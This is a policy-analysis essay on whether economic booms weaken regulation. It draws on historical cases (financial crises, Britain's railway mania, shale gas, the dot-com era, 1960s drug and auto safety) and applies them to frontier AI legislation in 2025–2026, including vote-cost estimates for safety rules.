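The legal historian Stuart Banner examined 300 years of securities regulation in England and the United States and found that most major new rules came soon after a crash. In Banner's account, many people always distrust speculation, but their view prevails only after prices have fallen. The Bubble Act is a partial exception, since Parliament passed it while shares were still rising. According to Dagher, the South Sea Company had pushed for the act to suppress companies competing with it for investors' money. This fits Callander's expectation that leading companies will lobby for rules that hold back their rivals.

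The more money a crisis costs a government, the more that government seems to tighten its banking rules afterward. Dagher found this pattern by comparing four rounds of a World Bank survey of banking rules, taken between 2001 and 2011. But a scandal can also lead to tighter rules, even without a severe recession. The US recession of 2001 was short and mild, yet Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telecom company WorldCom. The act created a board to oversee auditors and made it harder for them to earn consulting fees from the companies they audited. Regulators had tried to limit such conflicts of interest during the boom, with little success, but after the scandals the act passed 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

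The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed a much worse crisis and went much further. It raised capital requirements, created an agency to protect borrowers and gave regulators a way to wind down large financial firms. The act ran to almost 2,300 pages but left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write 390 rules. By the end of 2015 they had finished 267 and had not yet proposed 83 of the others.

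John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that such delays help explain why rules weaken again. In normal times, banks are well organized and have a lot at stake, while the people bank failures would hurt are scattered and pay little attention. A crash makes the public angry enough for politicians to overcome the banks' resistance. The anger then fades, but the banks' lobbyists keep working on budgets, exemptions and unfinished rules. Coffee calls this rise and fall of regulation a "regulatory sine curve."

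Dodd-Frank partly followed this path. Dagher wrote in ProMarket in March 2018 that share prices had been breaking records when the Trump administration promised to roll the act back, and that the Senate had just voted for relief for small and mid-sized banks. The law that followed automatically applied the strictest rules only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that lower standards and a less assertive approach had made supervision less effective.

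The boom may not have been necessary for this rollback. In 2012, when unemployment was around 8 percent, the Republican presidential candidate, Mitt Romney, promised to repeal Dodd-Frank, arguing that it hurt growth. He lost, and the rollback came only after Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress. Growth may have made the public less worried about banks, but the change of government gave opponents of the act the power to weaken it.

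Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the deeper problem is that legislators write rules in a panic. She argues that Congress filled Sarbanes-Oxley with old proposals that were already available, although much of the research at the time gave little reason to expect them to work. For example, most studies had not found that auditors did worse work when they also sold consulting services to a client. Romano recommends that laws passed in a crisis expire or be reviewed after a few years, once better evidence is available.

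Coffee objects that this would give lobbyists control over the laws again just as the public stopped paying attention. If reform is possible only after a crash, a legislature that waits for calm may never act. The economist Alan Blinder has argued, in a paper that Dagher cites, that regulating too strictly after a crisis may even be right, because the rules will weaken over time.

Both sides of this argument assume that a country can recover from a crash and learn from it. Economies do recover from banking crises, terrible as they are, and legislators can see afterwards roughly what went wrong. But legislators would learn little from a fall in AI share prices about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attack with such a weapon would be a far worse way to learn than a bank failure. Romano's criticism is still useful for frontier AI, because legislators are likely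 to pass the proposals they have at hand when an accident happens. Researchers and officials can test those proposals and work out the details beforehand, even while a boom makes them impossible to pass.

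## Did booms in railways, shale gas and the internet weaken regulation too?

The shale gas boom is the best evidence that growth can weaken regulation. It did so mainly by changing who won elections. The other cases are less clear. Britain closed its railway advisory board as the mania of the 1840s peaked, but Parliament kept rejecting about half of all schemes. The United States chose light rules for the internet before most of the dot-com boom. In the 1960s, Congress passed strict new laws on drugs and cars during a long expansion, after scandals drew attention to the people these products had harmed.

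### Britain's railway mania

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that the British Parliament authorized 91 miles of new railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. The railway spending was roughly 7 percent of GDP, almost three times the share that the United States now spends on data centers.

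Every new line needed its own act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. In 1844 the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, set up a five-member railway board under the Earl of Dalhousie to examine proposed lines and advise Parliament on them. The board could not veto a line or plan one itself. It employed no railway engineers, and *The Times* doubted that it could properly investigate even a quarter of the proposals.

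The board soon lost much of its authority. In February 1845 Viscount Howick noted that its reports were "not to be conclusive," according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Another member asked whether the committees that decided on railway bills were to be "mere puppets of the Board of Trade" (Hansard). Hansard also records a complaint that one committee of five had to judge 23 bills. In 1848 a peer recalled that almost everyone had expected the government to support its own board, but that it soon proved unwilling to (Hansard). The government closed the board in mid-1845, around the time railway shares peaked, and returned its work to the department's ordinary committee.

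Although the boom seems to have swept away a regulator, Parliament followed almost all of the board's recommendations in 1845, according to *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko 2016). That year it passed 121 railway acts after considering 249 schemes. In 1846, without the board, it passed 272 after considering 558. The approval rate was 49 percent in both years, so Parliament became no less selective about individual schemes, but it approved more than twice as many because it considered more than twice as many. To limit the total amount of building, Parliament would have had to become stricter as applications increased.

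A stronger board might not have helped. The railway board, like Ireland's bank supervisors before 2008, shared some of the beliefs behind the boom it was supposed to examine. Most people at the time, including Prime Minister Robert Peel, believed that railways should run as directly as possible between big cities, and the board endorsed a prominent line of this kind. But most passengers made short trips, and by the early 1850s many experts regarded the direct lines as expensive mistakes.

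### Members who traded votes

To keep private interests out of its decisions, Parliament barred members from sitting on a committee considering a railway if they had invested in it or their constituents had a local interest in it. *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) found that members got around this rule by trading votes. For example, a member for Yorkshire might judge a Cornish railway while a member for Cornwall judged a Yorkshire one, and each could approve the other's line.

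They combined lists of railway investors, the routes of proposed lines and the membership of each committee to find pairs and trios of members who could help one another by trading votes. The companies had settled their routes and initial investors before Parliament assigned members to committees, so members could not have chosen their investments to create these opportunities. A member's success in getting railways approved was strongly related to the success of possible trading partners, which should not have happened if nobody traded votes.

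The study estimates that vote trading accounted for 73 of the companies approved in 1845 and 1846, or about a quarter. These companies were worth less on the stock market than others, and investors' total loss was between a third of a percent and 1 percent of GDP. The committees did not publish individual votes, so the study infers the trades from the committees' decisions.

Closing the board probably did not cause the vote trading, which accounted for about 34 percent of approvals in 1845, when the board was still giving advice, and 16 percent in 1846. But the boom gave more legislators a personal stake. The investor lists included 42 members of Parliament in 1845 and 120 in 1846.

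All of this concerned which railways to build, not how to run them safely. Under an 1842 act, the Board of Trade had to inspect new lines and could investigate accidents, according to The Peel Web, a history website. Inspections continued during and after the mania. Britain therefore weakened its economic oversight of railways but kept its main safety check. However, governments of both parties tolerated frequent lawbreaking by railway companies, according to Odlyzko.

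Britain had another railway mania in the 1860s, which added about as much track as the first. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, lists looser government regulation among the things that made it possible. In that case looser regulation helped cause the boom, which is the reverse of a boom weakening regulation.

### Shale gas and elections

Shale booms provide a better test because geology largely determined which places had one. Geologists had mapped the main shale formations decades before companies could extract much gas from them. That changed in about 2003, when companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which uses water and chemicals to break up the rock. In the Haynesville formation, which lies under Louisiana and Texas, the payment landowners received for signing a lease rose within a year from a few hundred dollars an acre to between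 $10,000 and $30,000. At the highest price, the owner of a square mile would receive $19.2 million before any drilling.

Fedaseyeu and colleagues studied elections from 1996 to 2012 in the seven states with the largest shale booms. They compared how the vote changed in places where drilling increased with how it changed elsewhere. But Republican areas might have allowed more drilling, in which case politics would have caused the boom. They therefore also predicted drilling from two things local politicians could not control: the total number of wells drilled in all seven states and each area's share of the shale. If companies drilled 1,000 wells in a year, an area with 2 percent of the shale would have a predicted 20 wells. This method gave similar results, although some estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

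Voters in shale boom areas moved toward the party that supported the industry rather than the party in office. A typical shale boom raised the Republican share of the vote in House elections by 3.2 percentage points. The gain was 4.5 points where a Democrat held the seat and close to zero where a Republican did. Democratic incumbents became 23 points more likely to lose their seats. Seventeen seats that moved from Democrats to Republicans were in areas with shale development, equal to nearly half of the Republican majority in 2015.

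### How the shale boom changed environmental votes

Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen (2018), in *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict*, examined what this meant for regulation by comparing congressional districts on either side of the edge of the Marcellus formation in the northeastern United States. A district counted as having shale if the formation lay under at least a fifth of its area. The sample had 55 districts in 14 states, and neighboring districts were similar enough that which ones had gas was close to random.

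The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, records whether each member of Congress votes for or against the environment on important bills. Cooper and colleagues compared these records for 2003–2004, before the boom reached the region, with those for 2010–2011:

| Districts | Chance of a pro-environment vote, 2003–2004 | Chance of a pro-environment vote, 2010–2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
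| With shale | 43 percent | 33 percent | −10 points |
| Without shale | 38 percent | 43 percent | +5 points |

If the districts with shale had followed the same trend as their neighbors, their support would have risen by 5 points, but it fell by 10. The boom's estimated effect was therefore a drop of 15 points, or up to 20 in estimates that controlled for more differences. Because the comparison subtracts the general trend, the national Republican landslide of 2010 cannot by itself explain the result.

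The change came mostly from new members. Districts with shale became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican than they would have been had they followed the trend in neighboring districts. By 2013, the average House Republican voted for the environment less than 10 percent of the time, compared with almost 90 percent for the average Democrat. Voting changed much less in districts that stayed with the same party. Fedaseyeu and colleagues also found that members who stayed in office hardly changed their votes, and that Democrats who did become more conservative were no more likely to keep their seats.

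A boom can therefore affect rules that have nothing to do with it, since voters who choose a candidate because of shale also get that candidate's positions on other issues. Cooper and colleagues estimated that support for environmental rules fell by 18 points on energy and drilling and by 7 points on issues unrelated to shale, although the difference between these figures could be due to chance. Fedaseyeu and colleagues found that the average civil liberties score of members from boom areas fell by about 15 points on a 100-point scale.

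Fracking also helped Republicans in ways other than changing voters' minds. *Voters and Donors* (2022) found that it reduced turnout and increased political donations, both to the party's benefit. Donors shared in the profits without having to live near the wells. People hurt by the boom could also turn against regulation. *Sources of Partisan Change* (Gazmararian, 2025) studied coal communities that lost customers to cheap shale gas. Voters there blamed environmental regulation for the decline and moved toward the Republicans, especially where they could not see the shale boom for themselves.

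Cooper and colleagues' evidence on elections after the boom comes only from 2010, when much of the environmental damage might not yet have appeared. The votes of individual members of Congress also do not show that any federal law became weaker. And the boom created opponents as well as supporters. New York and Vermont stopped fracking, and by August 2015, 487 American municipalities had passed measures against it. But in states that favored drilling, courts and legislatures repeatedly overruled local bans when companies or others challenged them. Towns that restrict data centers could also be overruled.

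The shale result may not carry over to AI. Shale made many local landowners rich, whereas a data center usually pays its neighbors little. The parties also disagreed sharply about fracking, which 66 percent of Republicans and 26 percent of Democrats supported in one poll. On AI safety, Republicans and Democrats in Congress hold similar positions on average, so replacing one with the other would change little. If the parties came to disagree on AI safety, a boom that helped the more lenient party could weaken safety rules even if no voter had thought about those rules.

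### The internet in the 1990s

The US government adopted the most important of its light rules for the internet early, though they are often associated with the dot-com boom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996. The law does not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, so someone who is defamed online can usually sue only the person who wrote the post. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive messages. Members of Congress worried that such rulings would discourage companies from removing anything.

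The House approved the liability shield by 420 votes to 4 on August 4, 1995. Five days later the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public, which many people regard as the start of the internet boom. The 1996 law that contained the shield also made it a crime to show indecent material to children online, and that ban ended only because the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997. Congress was evidently willing to regulate the internet strictly when it saw a danger to children.

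In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. In October 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, along with taxes that singled out online sales. Even then, most of the boom was still to come:

| Date | Event | Nasdaq index, approximately |
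|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Liability shield becomes law | 1,100 |
| July 1997 | Framework for electronic commerce | 1,400 |
| October 1998 | Tax moratorium | 1,700 |
| March 2000 | Peak of the boom | 5,000 |

More than four-fifths of the rise in share prices between the first and last of these dates came after the tax moratorium. Officials hoped for growth and the economy was already doing well, so early enthusiasm may have influenced them. But hoping a young industry will grow is different from being afraid to interrupt a boom that the economy already depends on.

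Both parties' belief in light regulation explains the light internet rules better than the boom does, because the rules did not become stricter after the crash. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked Congress for a general online privacy law, but Congress did not pass one. By late 2001 internet shares had collapsed, yet the commission's new chairman no longer wanted the law, and Congress extended the tax moratorium. Congress made the ban on internet access taxes permanent in 2016. The liability shield also survived the crash.

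Congress did make an exception for children. The 1998 spending act that contained the tax moratorium also required websites to get parents' permission before collecting personal information from children under 13.

### Drugs and cars in the 1960s

The US economy grew by more than 6 percent in both 1962 and 1966, during an expansion that lasted almost nine years. In each of those two years, Congress imposed strict safety rules on a large and profitable industry.

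The first law dealt with medicines. Under a 1938 act, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, but other senators had weakened his bill. In July 1962 *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. In Europe and elsewhere, thousands of women who took it during pregnancy had given birth to children with missing or shortened limbs. By October Congress had unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

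This is one of the closest precedents for requiring approval before the release of a frontier AI model. Kelsey had delayed the drug, so very few of the victims were American, yet the disaster abroad was enough to change US law. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the rule cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers attribute part of the decline to other causes. The case is an imperfect example of regulation during a boom, because share prices had fallen sharply in the first half of 1962.

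Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year by 1966. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in late 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to make cars safer and chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee. That September a new law gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for all new cars, and nobody in either house of Congress had voted against the final version.

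Before each law passed, the public could picture the victims, and a scandal made the issue hard for politicians to avoid. Road deaths had been high for decades without leading to federal standards, so victims alone were not enough. Nader's conflict with General Motors gave the public someone to blame. Kefauver's bill was ready when the thalidomide story broke, so Congress didn't have to draft one in a hurry.

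The industries could afford the new rules as well. General Motors told senators in 1965 that it had earned $1.7 billion the year before, and it spent only about $1 million on safety research. Every manufacturer selling cars in the United States had to meet the same standards, so none could undercut the others by leaving out seat belts. Prosperity probably made the laws easier to pass, because companies could pay for the changes without laying off workers.

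The 1960s were also unusual in ways largely unrelated to growth. Americans trusted the federal government far more than they do now, and Democrats held large majorities in both houses. These two laws show that Congress can regulate strictly during an expansion, but not how often it does.

### How AI compares

The table compares the features that seem most likely to predict weaker scrutiny.

| Case | Would rules threaten many people's gains? | Visible victims | Public attention | Could the industry absorb the cost? | What happened |
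|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1844–1846 | Yes, those of investors and towns that wanted a line | Few from bad schemes until the crash | High | No, rejection stopped a scheme | Board closed, approval rate unchanged, safety inspections kept |
| Shale gas, 2003–2012 | Yes, those of landowners and workers | Some near the wells | High near the wells | Not if rules stopped drilling | Less support in Congress for environmental rules, but some state and local bans |
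| Internet, 1996–1998 | Not many yet | Few, except children | Low | Not for small websites facing lawsuits | Light rules, mostly before the peak |
| Drugs, 1962 | No | Yes | Very high | Yes | Approval before sale |
| Cars, 1966 | No | Yes | Very high | Yes | Binding safety standards |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Possibly those of shareholders | Few so far | High for AI, low for technical rules | Yes for testing, less clear for long delays | State reporting laws and a federal policy that has become stricter |

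The five past cases suggest that popularity alone does not protect an industry from regulation. They cannot show which feature matters most, especially since several features tend to occur together. Most American families owned a car in 1966, and they accepted safety standards because nobody was proposing to take the car away. A ban on fracking, by contrast, would have ended landowners' royalties. Testing requirements for frontier AI look more like car standards, since people could keep using the models they already have.

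AI most resembles the cases of weak scrutiny in that it lacks visible victims. No accident with a frontier model has yet led to stricter rules for AI, as thalidomide did for drugs. Many people worry about AI, but a group of injured families would give a legislator more reason to insist on a particular testing rule than general worry does. The thalidomide case suggests that an accident could change this quickly, even if it happened outside the United States.

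In the railway case, legislators' own investments also mattered, but members of Parliament had to trade votes with each other to advance those interests. A public fund that owned AI shares would give the whole government a similar stake, so this vote trading would be unnecessary.

AI companies could easily absorb the direct cost of most safety rules. Testing that cost the industry $1 billion a year would equal about 0.1 percent of what companies spend on data centers. Delay could cost much more, because a company that has borrowed to build data centers must pay interest while it waits for approval. Drug companies have faced that problem since 1962, but patents protect their new drugs from copies for years. An AI model can fall behind its competitors within months, so its developer has more reason to fight an approval requirement than a drug company does.

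## Would regulating frontier AI during a boom cost a government votes?

If voters reacted only to lost growth, most safety rules would lose a government very few votes. Furman's and Fair's estimates together imply that a rule that cut data center investment by a fifth in an election year would lose the president's party less than a tenth of a percentage point of the vote. The loss would be much larger if AI had already raised growth far above normal. American politicians became more willing to regulate frontier AI as the boom grew in 2026, although the binding rules they have passed so far are mostly cheap.

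### The record since 2024

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their largest models and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports. It caps fines at $1 million per violation and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

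New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $30 million and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine to $3 million, drop the ban and bring the rest close to California's law. Leaders in both states may have feared losing the industry, but Hochul also had a good reason to avoid rules that differed from California's.

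Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the idea was back by November and Republicans were openly split over it. On December 11, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

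House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Pressure on Congress then rose quickly. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI, a coalition cited a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from several whistleblowers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators proposed a "kill switch" for AI and a ban on superintelligence, but senators reportedly expected none of these ideas to advance (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

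On September 29 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. In December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring external auditors (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that this deadline is December 31, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

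Three bills now before Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Conditions for release | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | No |
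| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, though the president wanted to override them a year earlier. But only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Companies are also writing their own versions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated was much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

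### Europe and Britain

European governments retreated from some AI rules without an American-scale boom to protect. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces part of the retreat to 2023, when France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to such models 18 months earlier, before ChatGPT appeared and the French startup Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral."

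In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned law on AI liability. That November it proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. But the EU did not delay its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

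In 2024, Britain's government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but it has repeatedly postponed the bill. Kraus notes that it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in the meantime. The hope of attracting an AI industry seems to have influenced Britain and France more than the fear of harming an existing boom. The United States, too, adopted most of its light internet rules of the 1990s before the dot-com boom.

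### Did rules become harder to pass as the boom grew?

The five largest US spenders on data centers invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). As their investment doubled, the Trump administration went from fighting state rules to checking advanced models before release, a shift toward regulation that suggests growth alone does not determine policy. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

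The boom may still have had some influence. Better AI attracts investment and frightens people, so investment and fear can rise together even if the investment makes politicians more cautious about regulating. Congress still hasn't passed a frontier safety law, and the California and New York bills lost their strict provisions before either governor signed. In the United States, the boom has coincided with more rules, but so far they are mostly ones companies can easily afford.

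### What different rules would cost

There are few public estimates of what safety rules would cost frontier developers, so it helps to compare the cost of each kind of rule with the $840 billion a year that companies spend on the AI buildout.

| Kind of rule | Example | Likely effect on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | California and New York laws | Almost none |
| Outside audits | White House accord | Very small |
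| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Small if approval is quick, larger if it is slow or unpredictable |
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | Possibly large |
| Data center moratoria | Local bans | Large if many places adopt them |

Even if each of the six companies in the White House accord paid $100 million a year for safety audits, more than most large companies pay for financial audits, the total would be about 0.07 percent of spending on the buildout.

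Approval costs companies more because they have to wait for it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $41 billion. If the owner borrowed all of it at 7 percent, the interest would be about $240 million a month, so a three-month wait would cost about $720 million if the campus earned nothing in the meantime. The true cost should be much lower, because the owner could still sell access to older models or train the next one. A long or unpredictable wait could do more harm, because investors might not build the next campus.

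The effects of limits on capability growth are the hardest to estimate. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator restrict how fast models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. Companies are building data centers partly because they expect better models to create more demand, so a strict limit could reduce investment and share prices. A limit only on fully automated AI research might have much less effect.

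Data center moratoria affect the buildout most directly but do little to make models safer. They also cost the economy far more than testing would, but given the local votes of 2026, the public may still reward politicians for them.

### From a smaller buildout to votes

Furman's simulation and the 2018 version of Fair's equation published by PollyVote can turn a cut in the buildout into an estimate of lost votes. Suppose a new rule reduces the buildout by a fifth during a presidential election year:

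1. The buildout is about 2.5 percent of GDP, so a fifth of it is 0.5 percent of GDP. That is $168 billion, or about four one-gigawatt campuses.
2. In Furman's simulation, extra spending of 1.3 percent of GDP raised GDP by only 0.3 percent, or about 23 cents for each dollar. Cutting spending by 0.5 percent of GDP would therefore lower GDP by about 0.12 percent.
3. If the loss builds up evenly over the year, growth is about 0.12 percentage points lower.
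4. Each point of election-year growth is worth 0.673 points of the vote, so the party in office loses about 0.08 points.

In an electorate of 150 million people, 0.08 points is about 120,000 votes. That could decide an extremely close election, but it would only lower a party's chance of winning an otherwise tied race from 50 percent to about 49. If the smaller buildout also lowered average inflation over the term by 0.11 percentage points, the loss would disappear. Some reduction is plausible because Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has seen signs that AI investment is raising the price of chips, software and construction labor (Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026)).

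A rule could also lower AI share prices. Stock market gains account for the other 0.3 percent of GDP in Furman's simulation. If AI shares lost half of those gains (a fall of a third for a stock that had tripled), GDP would be about 0.15 percent lower and the party in office would lose about 0.1 percentage points of the vote. This estimate probably overstates the first-year effect, because households take time to adjust their spending.

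The results change if AI has already sharply raised growth. Suppose GDP per person is growing at 6 percent a year, about four points above normal, and a rule reduces this to 5 percent. The party in office then loses 0.67 percentage points of the vote. If the rule reduces growth to 3 percent, the party loses 2 points from slower growth and another 2.4 because three quarterly growth rates in the election year fall below Fair's 3.2 percent threshold for strong growth.

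| Case | Change in growth | Change in the party's vote share | Chance of winning an otherwise tied race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildout falls by a fifth | −0.12 points | −0.08 points | 49 percent |
| AI shares lose half their gains | −0.15 points | −0.10 points | 49 percent |
| Buildout's excess and all its stock gains disappear | −0.5 points | −0.34 points | 46 percent |
| AI-driven growth slows from 6 to 5 percent | −1 point | −0.67 points | 41 percent |
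| AI-driven growth slows from 6 to 3 percent | −3 points | −4.4 points | 7 percent |

The last case would worry a president, but growth of 3 percent per person is still good by normal standards. Voters would notice the lost growth only if the economy had already been growing at 6 percent. Introducing a costly rule before growth takes off would therefore be politically safer than slowing growth that voters already enjoy.

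The loss should be even smaller in congressional elections, where Fair finds that the economy matters less. Brookings found that changes in House seats at midterms since 2000 closely followed the swing in the national vote. In 2026 the Republicans lost between two and three seats for each point of the swing, so a loss of 0.08 points, which moves the gap between the parties by 0.16, would mean losing less than half a seat, and possibly none. Grossmann's *What Predicts Midterm Election Results?* describes an interview in which the political scientist Carlos Algara discussed 80 years of data. In those data, economic statistics explained nothing about congressional votes that presidential approval and the ideological direction of public opinion could not.

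### The case that regulation would hurt growth

Opponents of strict rules can reasonably object that Furman's simulation leaves out higher productivity, which they expect to be AI's main contribution. Stephen Moore, a co-founder of the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, calls AI the "single greatest productivity revolution" in American history (Compton, 2026, *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach*). His group also expects AI to help with housing costs and move workers into more valuable jobs.

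Delaying such gains could be expensive. If AI would raise productivity growth by one percentage point a year for a decade, as in Goldman Sachs's more cautious forecast, a rule that delayed the whole process by a year would lower output by about 1 percent in each year of the decade, or about $340 billion a year at today's prices. By comparison, cutting the buildout by a fifth would lower GDP by about $40 billion. More people could also die if the delay held back medical research. Rules with fixed costs burden small companies most, as O argued for Mistral, so they could leave a few large developers with less competition.

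This argument is strongest against long delays and limits on capability growth, and much weaker against tests that take a few weeks. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the lack of a newer model is not what limits most firms' productivity. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, has said that companies tell her they have not yet seen the productivity gains (Axios). A bank that has barely started using last year's model would lose little if this year's arrived three months late.

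Supporters of regulation also argue that safety helps growth, because people and businesses are more willing to use a technology they trust. Open Magazine reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar point at the White House about the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. Weigel cites a November 2025 poll in which only 32 percent of Americans felt confident about AI and 17 percent wanted to use more of it in everyday life.

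However, AI use has grown quickly despite this distrust, so there is little evidence that rules would increase everyday use. The argument is more plausible for hospitals, banks and other buyers that could face lawsuits if a model failed, because an outside audit could give them something to rely on. Zuckerberg was also speaking about a voluntary accord, and a company can value public confidence while opposing a law that would let the government stop its products.

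A serious accident could damage growth more than most rules would. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades. Orders had already collapsed because of high costs and weak demand for electricity, but the accident made a recovery harder. An AI industry that depends on investors' expectations could also suffer long after the direct damage from an accident was over.

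### The political cost of doing nothing

The vote estimate leaves out what would happen if voters blamed the government for an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that the party in office would lose 3 points of the vote after a major AI accident. A rule that lost the party 0.08 points through slower growth would make up that loss if it lowered the chance of such an accident before the election by about 2.7 percentage points. The rule would have to lower the risk by more if voters blamed only the company, or if they rallied behind the president after an accident, as they sometimes do in a crisis.

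Governments may still hesitate to regulate because voters rarely thank them for preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though preparedness saved far more money. A president could therefore decide it's politically safer to respond generously to an AI accident than to annoy companies beforehand. That would be a poor strategy if the accident did more damage than relief could repair.

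But voters might reward the regulation itself. The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in 2025. Weigel wrote that the attack boosted Bores, who had not been close to the front of the race. He also reported that Democrats won that November wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, for example by demanding that companies pay more for their data centers' energy. Democrats did well overall that month, so the limits may have had little to do with those wins.

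Politicians in both parties now seem to see a political advantage in AI rules. Hashim and colleagues mention two recent articles by members of Congress about the next presidential election. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argued that his party should offer safeguards that still let the country move fast. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argued that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver rules. Politicians who think this way will not avoid regulating for fear of losing votes, though they may still prefer milder rules.

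Defending the boom did not make voters trust Republicans with the economy, either. In September 2018, Americans told Gallup by 47 to 42 percent that Republicans would do better than Democrats at keeping the country prosperous. In September 2026, they preferred Democrats by 51 to 37 percent, according to Rattner. High prices probably explain most of this change. Still, a party gains little by warning that AI rules would endanger growth if voters do not trust it with the economy.

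The estimate also gives a lost dollar of growth the same weight wherever in the country it is lost. In a presidential election, a canceled data center in a closely divided state could matter more than the national figures suggest, especially if the company publicly blamed the new rule. Construction workers would know they had lost their jobs, while people spared higher electricity bills might never realize it.

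### If the boom ends in a crash

A crash could come without any new regulation. In 2026, the largest technology companies' data center spending is on course to exceed their combined cash flow from operations for the first time, so they increasingly rely on outside funding. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how developers and investment funds own many data centers, borrow to build them and lease them to a few technology companies. If one of those companies canceled its leases, the owner might be unable to repay its lenders. The lenders could take over the building, but chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Because some of the obligations are hard to see, investors might not know who would lose money next and could stop lending to everyone.

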